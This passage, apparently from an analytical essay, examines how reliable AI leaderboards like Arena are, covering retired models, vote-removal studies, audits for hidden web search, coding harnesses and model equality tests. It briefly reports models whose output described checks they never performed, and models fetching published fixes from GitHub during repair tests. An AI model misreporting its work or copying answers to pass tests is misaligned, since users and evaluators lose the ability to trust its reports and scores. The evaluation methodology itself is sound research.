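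Reweighting also doesn't correct for changes in prompts or voters. P(Aₜ) is the chance of showing a pair of models, regardless of the prompt or voter. If two models were compared only in 2023, the votes reflect what people asked and liked in 2023, and a larger weight makes those old preferences count for more. Arena could also weight votes by language or type of prompt, but only for kinds of prompt the pair had received.

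In May 2026, Arena began counting battles created partway through ordinary chats, which have longer and harder prompts. It planned to add such votes going back to March and warned that the scores of models active in that period might shift slightly. Models that Arena retired before March have no votes of this kind, so their scores are still based on an easier mix of prompts.

### A retired model in a changing world

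Singh and colleagues simulated this with four imaginary models (W, X, Y and Z) and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles used mostly task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards task 2. In one version, all four models competed throughout, while in the other, Z was retired after the first 1,000 battles.

Z was bad at task 1 but good at task 2, where its chance of beating X, for instance, rose from 10% to 80%. If the two tasks are equally common overall, the win rates listed in the paper imply the ranking W, X, Z, Y with no model retired. Retiring Z changes every model's position, and the ranking becomes X, W, Y, Z.

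Z drops to last place because it is never tested on task 2, where it would do better. More surprisingly, X overtakes W, although neither of them was retired. X beat Z in most of their early battles, and the two never meet on task 2, where X would usually lose. X's early wins over Z therefore raise its score without later losses to offset them.

Reweighting every pair equally would make this worse, because the battles against Z, which are few and old, would count for more. If each half of the simulation contained only one kind of task, reweighting would widen X's lead over W from roughly 20 points to more than 50.

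The simulation shows that retirement can reorder the models that remain, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens on Arena. Z's results against X change by the equivalent of more than 600 points, far more than a gradual change in Arena's prompts is likely to produce. W and X also started nearly level. The listed win rates put W only about 9 points ahead, and with 2,000 battles the margin of error on that difference is about 25 points, so either model could come first by luck in a single run.

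Two versions of GPT-4 competed on Arena at different times in 2023. The March version left on 27 June, when OpenAI's service switched to the June version. When LMSYS separated their votes, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The 49-point gap corresponds to winning about 57% of decisive votes.

LMSYS suggested three explanations. Arena's users might have changed after June, the March version might have benefited from not having been compared with newer models, or people might really have preferred it. To find out, LMSYS brought the March version back and matched it against newer models, including its successor. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well. This makes a real preference the most likely explanation, although 1,000 votes are too few to measure the gap precisely.

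Bringing a retired model back is the best available test of its old score, because the new votes come from current prompts and voters. This is often impossible for proprietary models, which their developers may have switched off. Arena could host models with public weights itself, yet it had retired a larger share of them than of proprietary models.

### Keeping the models connected

Retiring models could also break the chain of battles that puts all models on one scale. Singh and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that a best set of finite ratings exists only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one battle against the other. If one group won every battle between them, the fit keeps improving as the rating gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

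In another simulation, the researchers gave seven imaginary models known ratings between 1,000 and 1,450 and ran 2,000 battles. When any two models could meet, the fitted ratings put them all in the correct order. When the researchers restricted which pairs could meet, the fitted ratings misplaced the four weakest models.

Those models had ratings only 50 to 100 points apart, and the simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a connected set of pairings would have produced the right order with enough votes. The errors must have come either from groups with no battles between them or from too few battles between the models that linked the groups.

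Singh and colleagues show that heavy retirement could split Arena's battles into separate groups, but not that this has ever happened. It seems unlikely while each new model is compared with several existing ones before those retire. A more realistic concern is that old and new models are linked only through long chains of other models, with some error at every step. If four steps of 1,000 battles each link two models, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 43 points, twice what 1,000 direct battles would give. Arena has many chains between most models, which reduces the random error but does not remove errors that all the chains share, such as those caused by a change in what voters like.

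### Changing the leader by removing five votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) examines how much a finished ranking depends on individual votes. Its main dataset contains 57,477 human votes on 64 Arena models.

They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, without refitting the ranking each time. A vote has more influence if its result was surprising and if the two models have few other battles. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the effect.

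Removing five chosen votes, reversing three, or adding nine was enough to change the top model. Even 30 random changes barely moved the overall order.

The number five reflects how close the leaders were more than it reflects the ranking method. The average model in this dataset had about 1,800 battles, and removing one of its wins lowers its score by about 0.2 points, or up to twice that if the win was a surprise. Removing five votes can therefore close only a small gap, of a few points. The margin of error on a typical score was about 16 points, so it was never clear from the votes which of the two models was better.

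Other results in the paper support this reading. In Arena's web development data, which has far fewer votes, changing the leader took 179 removals. Changing the top three in the main dataset by adding ordinary battles was also hard and took about 120 of them. Even 30 carefully chosen reversals left the main ranking largely intact. The rank correlation was about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order.

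Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than their margins of error. Around 22nd place in the main dataset, meeting this test took 19 removals instead of 2. Across all their datasets, which include basketball and tennis results, it required about 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who look at the margins of error are therefore much harder to mislead than those who look only at the rank. LMArena has reported both since November 2025.

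Worst-case tests like these show that a plain first place can depend on a handful of votes. They don't show that the ranking is wrong, because the researchers picked the votes after seeing every result, and nothing suggests that ordinary mistakes follow the same pattern. They also don't show that an outsider could change the leader with five votes, because only Arena can delete votes, and a dishonest voter has to wait for the right models to appear and then recognise them.

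Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation, revealing pairs one at a time and letting a manipulator choose each result. Moving a chosen model into or out of a top group took about 74 actions on average, compared with 92 for an earlier method. The manipulator still knew which models were competing, so a real attack would take more effort.

The number of votes that must be removed to erase a lead also grows with the size of the sample. In the recent table where the leader had 4,273 votes and a 4-point lead, removing about 50 of its wins, or just over 1% of its votes, would erase the lead. Fewer removals would be needed if they were the most surprising wins.

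### Removing whole models

The researchers also removed entire models, along with all their battles. In the main dataset, removing the most influential model took out 6.2% of the votes and changed the rank of 28 others. One moved ten places, and five models entered or left the top ten. In a smaller set of expert judgements, removing the most influential model took out 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the others.

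Deleting a model and its battles from the data shows how much the other models' ranks depend on having faced it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues connect this to Arena's retirement of models, but a retired model's old battles normally stay in the data, so the other models keep their wins and losses against it.

It is also unclear how much of the reordering comes from a failure of the Bradley-Terry formula. Deleting 6.2% of the votes at random would also change some ranks, because many models have nearly equal scores. The paper does not report that comparison for whole models. The rank correlation fell by only 0.03, so about 98.5% of the remaining pairs kept their order.

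The best predictor of a model's influence was the number of battles it had been in, although the correlation was modest (0.41). This matters because the models Arena samples most often become the common opponents through which it compares the rest. If one of them has an unusual strength, such as web access, models that often face it could lose points relative to those that rarely do.

An evaluator can check for such effects using Arena's released code and votes. They could fit the ranking with every vote counting equally, fit it again with every pair counting equally, and then refit it leaving out each of the most frequently shown models in turn. They should also refit it after deleting the same number of votes at random, for comparison. If a lead disappears only when one opponent is left out, it depends on being paired with that opponent. The check can't cover pairs that never battled, so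 a suspicious result would still need new votes on those pairs.

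## An audit that could tell a search advantage from better reasoning

Refitting old votes cannot show what material a model retrieved or was given before it answered. Suppose a new model, A, takes first place on Text Arena, 35 points ahead of B, a strong model known to answer from training alone. Some users suspect that A searches the web, or that its developer feeds it extra material, and that the developer hasn't disclosed this. An auditor would have to find out whether A retrieves anything and, if so, how much of its lead would remain without retrieval.

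### Does the model look things up?

A's account of what it did is weak evidence. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions for its Alignment Index in October 2026 and found that the output of even leading models sometimes described checks they had not performed.

Questions about events from after A's training data ends are better. The published end date may be wrong, so the safest questions are about events after A joined Arena, such as last night's score in a minor football league. Walters and colleagues measured rates of 23% without search and about 92% with it for GPT-5.6 Luna. At those rates, a model would get about 5 of 20 such questions right without search and about 18 with it. A model with a 23% chance on each question would get 12 or more of the 20 right less than once in 2,000 attempts.

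The auditor should first turn off Arena's Auto-Mode, since it might send questions about current events to Search Arena. Even then, a high score doesn't prove that model A searches the web, because its developer could have put a daily news summary into the hidden instructions or switched to a more recently trained version.

The auditor can rule out both explanations by planting a fact. The auditor publishes a web page about an invented village whose church bell has 4,713 notches. If A gives that number when asked, it has almost certainly read the page, because the chance of guessing the number is one in ten thousand. The question must not contain the answer, and the page should be harmless. The auditor should take it down after the test.

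A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, because the search engine may not have indexed the page yet or A may search only certain websites. The auditor should therefore put the same question to a model known to search. If that model can't find the page either, A's failure is uninformative. If the other model finds the page every time and A fails on 60 different planted facts, A probably retrieves such facts less than 5% of the time. A could still search on other kinds of prompt, or draw on a private document collection that wouldn't include the planted pages.

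The two tests are more useful together. If A gets last night's scores right but none of the planted facts, the likely explanations are a news summary, newer training data or a search limited to news sites. If it gets both right, it has live access to the wider web.

Response times are a weaker clue. A search usually adds a delay, but so does long reasoning or a busy server. The auditor could compare response times on pairs of similar questions, such as who won a cup final last week and who won it in 1998. If A is consistently slower on the recent ones, it may be searching, or it may be reasoning for longer about whether it can answer. A developer could also avoid most of the search delay by storing popular results in advance.

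Complete tool logs, which record each search a model makes, should be enough to establish whether it searched. The data that Miroyan and colleagues released from Search Arena include the web addresses the models retrieved, so companies can supply these records. But a closed model runs on its developer's servers, and Arena sees only what the developer sends back. An empty log is therefore good evidence that the model didn't search only if someone independent can check how the developer produced the log.

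Cutting off the network is more reliable when the auditor can run the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested models on repairing real software. In early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A model that copies a repair can pass without working out what was wrong. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model.

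### How much of the lead comes from search

Even if A uses search, it may rank first for another reason. To measure the effect of search, the auditor needs to enter A and B twice each, once with search on and once with it off. The 2025 Gemini experiment switched search on and off for only one model, so it could not compare that model with a rival under equal conditions.

Here is an invented result, in Arena points relative to B without search.

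| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 35 |
| B | 0 | 15 |

A's published lead of 35 points compares the top right of this table with the bottom left. With search off for both, the lead is 10 points, and with search on for both it is 20. Search adds 25 points to A but only 15 to B, so A also benefits more from having it. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

(A with search − A without) − (B with search − B without) = 25 − 15 = 10

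If the interaction were zero, the lead would be the same whether both models searched or neither did. Here, the contribution of search to the published lead depends on how it is measured, because turning search off for A removes 25 points of that lead, while turning it on for B removes 15.

A's larger gain could come from finding better pages or from using them better. To separate the two, the auditor can turn off both models' search and paste the same retrieved pages into each prompt. If A's lead then disappears, it probably came from finding better pages. If the lead is larger with the pages than without them, A is probably better at using them, which is part of reasoning.

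A model trained to use its own search tool might do badly if the auditor forces both models to use the same one. Liu and Han cite a study in which one coding harness, the software around the model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. They also cite evidence that models fine-tuned with one harness can lose up to 29 percentage points when moved to another. Shared pages also avoid this problem, and the auditor should test both models with their own tools as well.

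All four entries should compete during the same weeks, with the site pairing them at random. The site should hide citations and instruct every entry not to mention its sources, since an answer that begins "according to this morning's reports" still reveals a search. Entering A twice under different labels would help check the set-up. If the two copies don't split their votes about evenly, something in the set-up is favouring one of them.

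### Splitting the prompts

An overall average can hide two effects that cancel out. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private programming tasks, once in Anthropic's own harness and once in a neutral one. With Anthropic's harness, the model scored 1.25 percentage points lower overall, but 9 points lower on the 61 tasks involving existing software projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming contest tasks.

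Arjmandi chose that division after seeing the results and says a new experiment is needed to confirm it. An auditor of A can avoid this weakness by deciding which prompts need current facts before anyone votes. Labellers should see only the prompts, because seeing an answer full of recent figures may lead them to decide that the prompt needed them.

The last part of the audit uses reasoning problems that search cannot help with, such as building a timetable under invented constraints or finding a bug in newly written code. Each problem should contain all the information needed to solve it and have an answer that can be checked. The problems must be new and unpublished, or A could look up the solutions. Scoring the answers for correctness also removes the effect of voters' tastes.

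The next table shows what the audit would find in four simple cases. All begin with the same 35-point lead, and the numbers are again invented.

| A compared with B | Only A has search | A also finds better pages | A reasons better | Voters prefer A's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As entered on Text Arena | +35 | +35 | +35 | +35 |
| Both with search off | 0 | 0 | +35 | +35 |
| Both with their own search | 0 | +20 | +35 | +35 |
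| Both given the same pages | 0 | 0 | +35 | +35 |
| As entered, prompts that need no current facts | 0 | 0 | about +35 | about +35 |
| New reasoning problems | Level | Level | A solves more | Level |

The last two columns differ only on the reasoning problems. So if A still leads without search, that alone doesn't show that it reasons better, because voters may just like how it writes. Style control would remove some of that advantage, but correct answers to new problems are better evidence of reasoning.

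Real results will usually be a mixture. They could also depend on the type of problem, since a model that is excellent at timetables may be average at finding bugs. The reasoning problems should therefore resemble the requests on which A gains its votes.

Only A's developer can switch off a search tool that runs on its own servers. If the developer refuses, an outsider can give B a search tool, compare the models on prompts that need no current facts, and test both on the new reasoning problems. The results would not measure exactly how much search helps A, but they could show whether A has any advantage on tasks where search is useless.

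### How many votes the audit needs

Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, where p is the true share of decisive votes that A wins, the required number is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk, and the 0.84 sets the power. The number of votes needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the votes needed.

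| True lead | A's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | Battles needed if 45% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 | 17,200 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 | 4,300 |
| 35 points | 55.0% | 780 | 1,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 | 700 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 | 180 |

These figures are for direct battles between two entries. The 45% is the share of ties in the Text Arena half of the Gemini experiment. That half had 299 decisive votes, which gave it only about a 40% chance of detecting a 35-point effect.

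An interaction takes more votes to detect than a single lead because it is the difference between two leads, each with its own error. Detecting a 35-point interaction would require about 1,550 decisive votes between A with search and A without it, and the same number for B.

Analyzing the prompts that need current facts separately can greatly reduce the number of votes an audit needs. In the first section's example, the searching model won 80% of battles on those prompts, which made up a tenth of the total, and 53% of battles overall. Distinguishing 53% from an even 50% would take about 2,200 decisive votes. The 80% win rate could be detected with about 20 decisive votes on prompts that need current facts, or about 200 across all prompts if they were sampled at random.

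Showing that a lead has disappeared takes more votes than showing that one exists. If A and B were exactly level without search, the auditor would need about 2,600 decisive votes for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 20 points. With fewer votes, a result near zero may only mean that the test was too small.

The reasoning problems need a large sample too, and twenty clever puzzles would not be enough to compare two leading models. Liu and Han calculate that, in their software tests, 45 tasks would reveal a difference of 12 percentage points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

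### HarnessTax and the software around a model

Arena has already helped test the same models in different software. In September 2026, it published HarnessTax, a joint study with the University of California, Berkeley, that tested 21 combinations of model and coding harness. PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community, lists seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each running in Claude Code, Codex CLI and a simpler open-source harness called Pi.

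The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two public programming tests, and each combination attempted every task three times. They started from each harness's default settings, chose its high-effort mode and limited each attempt to 100 turns. To compare costs, they applied the same price list to the tokens each combination used.

In *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026), changing the harness barely affected how many tasks a model solved, but it changed the cost of similar results by up to a factor of five. Fable 5 solved about 97% of its tasks in all three harnesses. Claude Code cost twice as much as Pi, partly because its first request to the model contained ten times as much text.

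This suggests that extra text around a model doesn't necessarily improve its work, but the test could hardly have shown an improvement for Fable 5, which had only 3% left to gain. Each test also had only thirty tasks, so the study could have missed moderate differences for individual models. Because the tasks were public, the models may have seen some of the solutions in training. On Real-SWE, which uses private company code, the newer Fable 5.1 solved only 38.8% of tasks, although those tasks may simply be harder.

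HarnessTax provides little evidence about the value of web search because the researchers deliberately removed search from one of its two tests. They blocked the tasks' outside network access, disabled the web tools in Claude Code and Codex, and rejected any request that offered the model a search tool hosted by its developer. The last step was necessary because blocking the auditor's network does not stop a search on the developer's servers. Rejecting these requests still would not stop a developer from adding search without declaring it.

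Other studies have mostly found that common harnesses have similar success rates. The research institute imec compared the same three harnesses on 64 tasks and found that the number solved differed by only a few. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points between three other harnesses, even though one used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. All but the largest gap could have been due to chance.

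Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most of this work lacks. On their 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and so did rerunning the same harness. Someone who ran each harness only once could easily have mistaken that variation for an effect of the harness.

The choice of harness mattered more for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 percentage points, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of the other harnesses by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An auditor therefore can't assume that A gains as little from its software as most models do.

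However, *How good is your harness?* statistically analyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the two tests in HarnessTax, and found that choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. The results may differ because the three popular products in HarnessTax are likely to be more alike than the full range of harnesses on a public leaderboard. Luck also inflates the best score among many entries, as it does with private variants on Arena.

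Smaller changes can also matter. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that success rates changed when a single harness began responding to stalled work and shortening older tool results as the model's context filled up. A full description of an Arena entry would therefore include whether the model can search and how much earlier text it receives.

### Do Arena and the public get the same model?

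An auditor who tests A through its public service learns about the Arena entry only if the two are the same system. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check this using only the answers.

The auditor sends the same prompts to both services several times and compares the answers position by position, counting how often the same token, or the same character, appears in the same place. Let M(P,P) be the average number of matches between two answers from the first service, M(Q,Q) the average for the second, and M(P,Q) the average when one answer comes from each. The test statistic is

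D = M(P,P) + M(Q,Q) − 2·M(P,Q)

If both services run the same model with the same settings, answers from different services match as often as answers from the same service, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two services many times and recalculates D each time.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting reduced-precision weights or a hidden watermark in a model's text. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. When Gao and colleagues compared different models, the test distinguished them almost every time, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

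They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The same test would very probably have shown that the experimental Maverick differed from the released version.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that running the same model on different software can produce false results. The test also had less than 20% power to detect reduced precision in the smaller model it examined, so a negative result doesn't prove that the two services are identical.

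Gao and colleagues asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia, which might not trigger a search. To find a search tool that only the Arena version has, the auditor should include questions about recent events and send them to both services at the same time, because search results change from hour to hour.

A developer might also notice the same prompt arriving ten times and answer it with the public version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service, and considers providers that substitute another model for only some requests. But the auditor must be able to run the genuine model as many times as needed, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

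### Who can run each test

Arena is in the best position to run a full audit because it controls the pairings and sends the prompts, but a finding against a paying customer would be awkward. Since February 2026, Arena has funded independent research through an academic partnerships programme. A university team could design the audit under that programme and publish the plan in advance. Arena would collect the votes, and the developer would provide a way to turn search on and off. The team would be more credible if someone other than Arena funded it.

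Many of the other advantages are easier to test. The table lists the most direct test for each. "Provider" means the company that runs the model.

| Advantage | Test that reveals it | Data needed | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed web search | Recent events and planted pages, then battles with search on and off | Answers to detect it; a search switch and new votes to measure it | Outsider can detect it; platform and provider can measure it |
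| More web pages per answer | Same model at two search settings | Votes on both settings | Platform; outsider with own voters |
| Hidden instructions or news summaries | Recent events without planted pages, then a model equality test | Repeated answers from Arena and the public service | Platform or outsider |
| Long or heavily formatted answers | Style control, then random removal of formatting | Published votes and answers; new votes for the random test | Outsider for style control; platform for the random test |
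| Many citations | Hiding or varying citations at random | New votes | Platform |
| Cheerful or flattering tone | Tone added to style control; flattery judged in light of the user's message | Whole conversations with votes | Platform or outsider |
| Convincing factual errors | Claim-by-claim checks | Answers and reliable sources | Platform or outsider |
| A special version tuned for voters | Model equality test and fresh votes for the release | Answers from both versions; votes after release | Outsider for answers; platform for votes |
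| Choosing the best of many variants | Score from fresh votes, published with the number and spread of variants | Private test records | Platform |
| Training on Arena prompts | Arena prompts against matched prompts from elsewhere | Blind judgements on both sets | Outsider |
| Favourable pairings | Refits with different weights and without each common opponent | Published votes | Outsider |
| Retirement of other models | New battles for retired models | Working copies of those models and new votes | Platform, with the provider for closed models |
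| Votes by a developer for its own model | Search for accounts that favour one model far more than other voters do | Votes linked to accounts | Platform |
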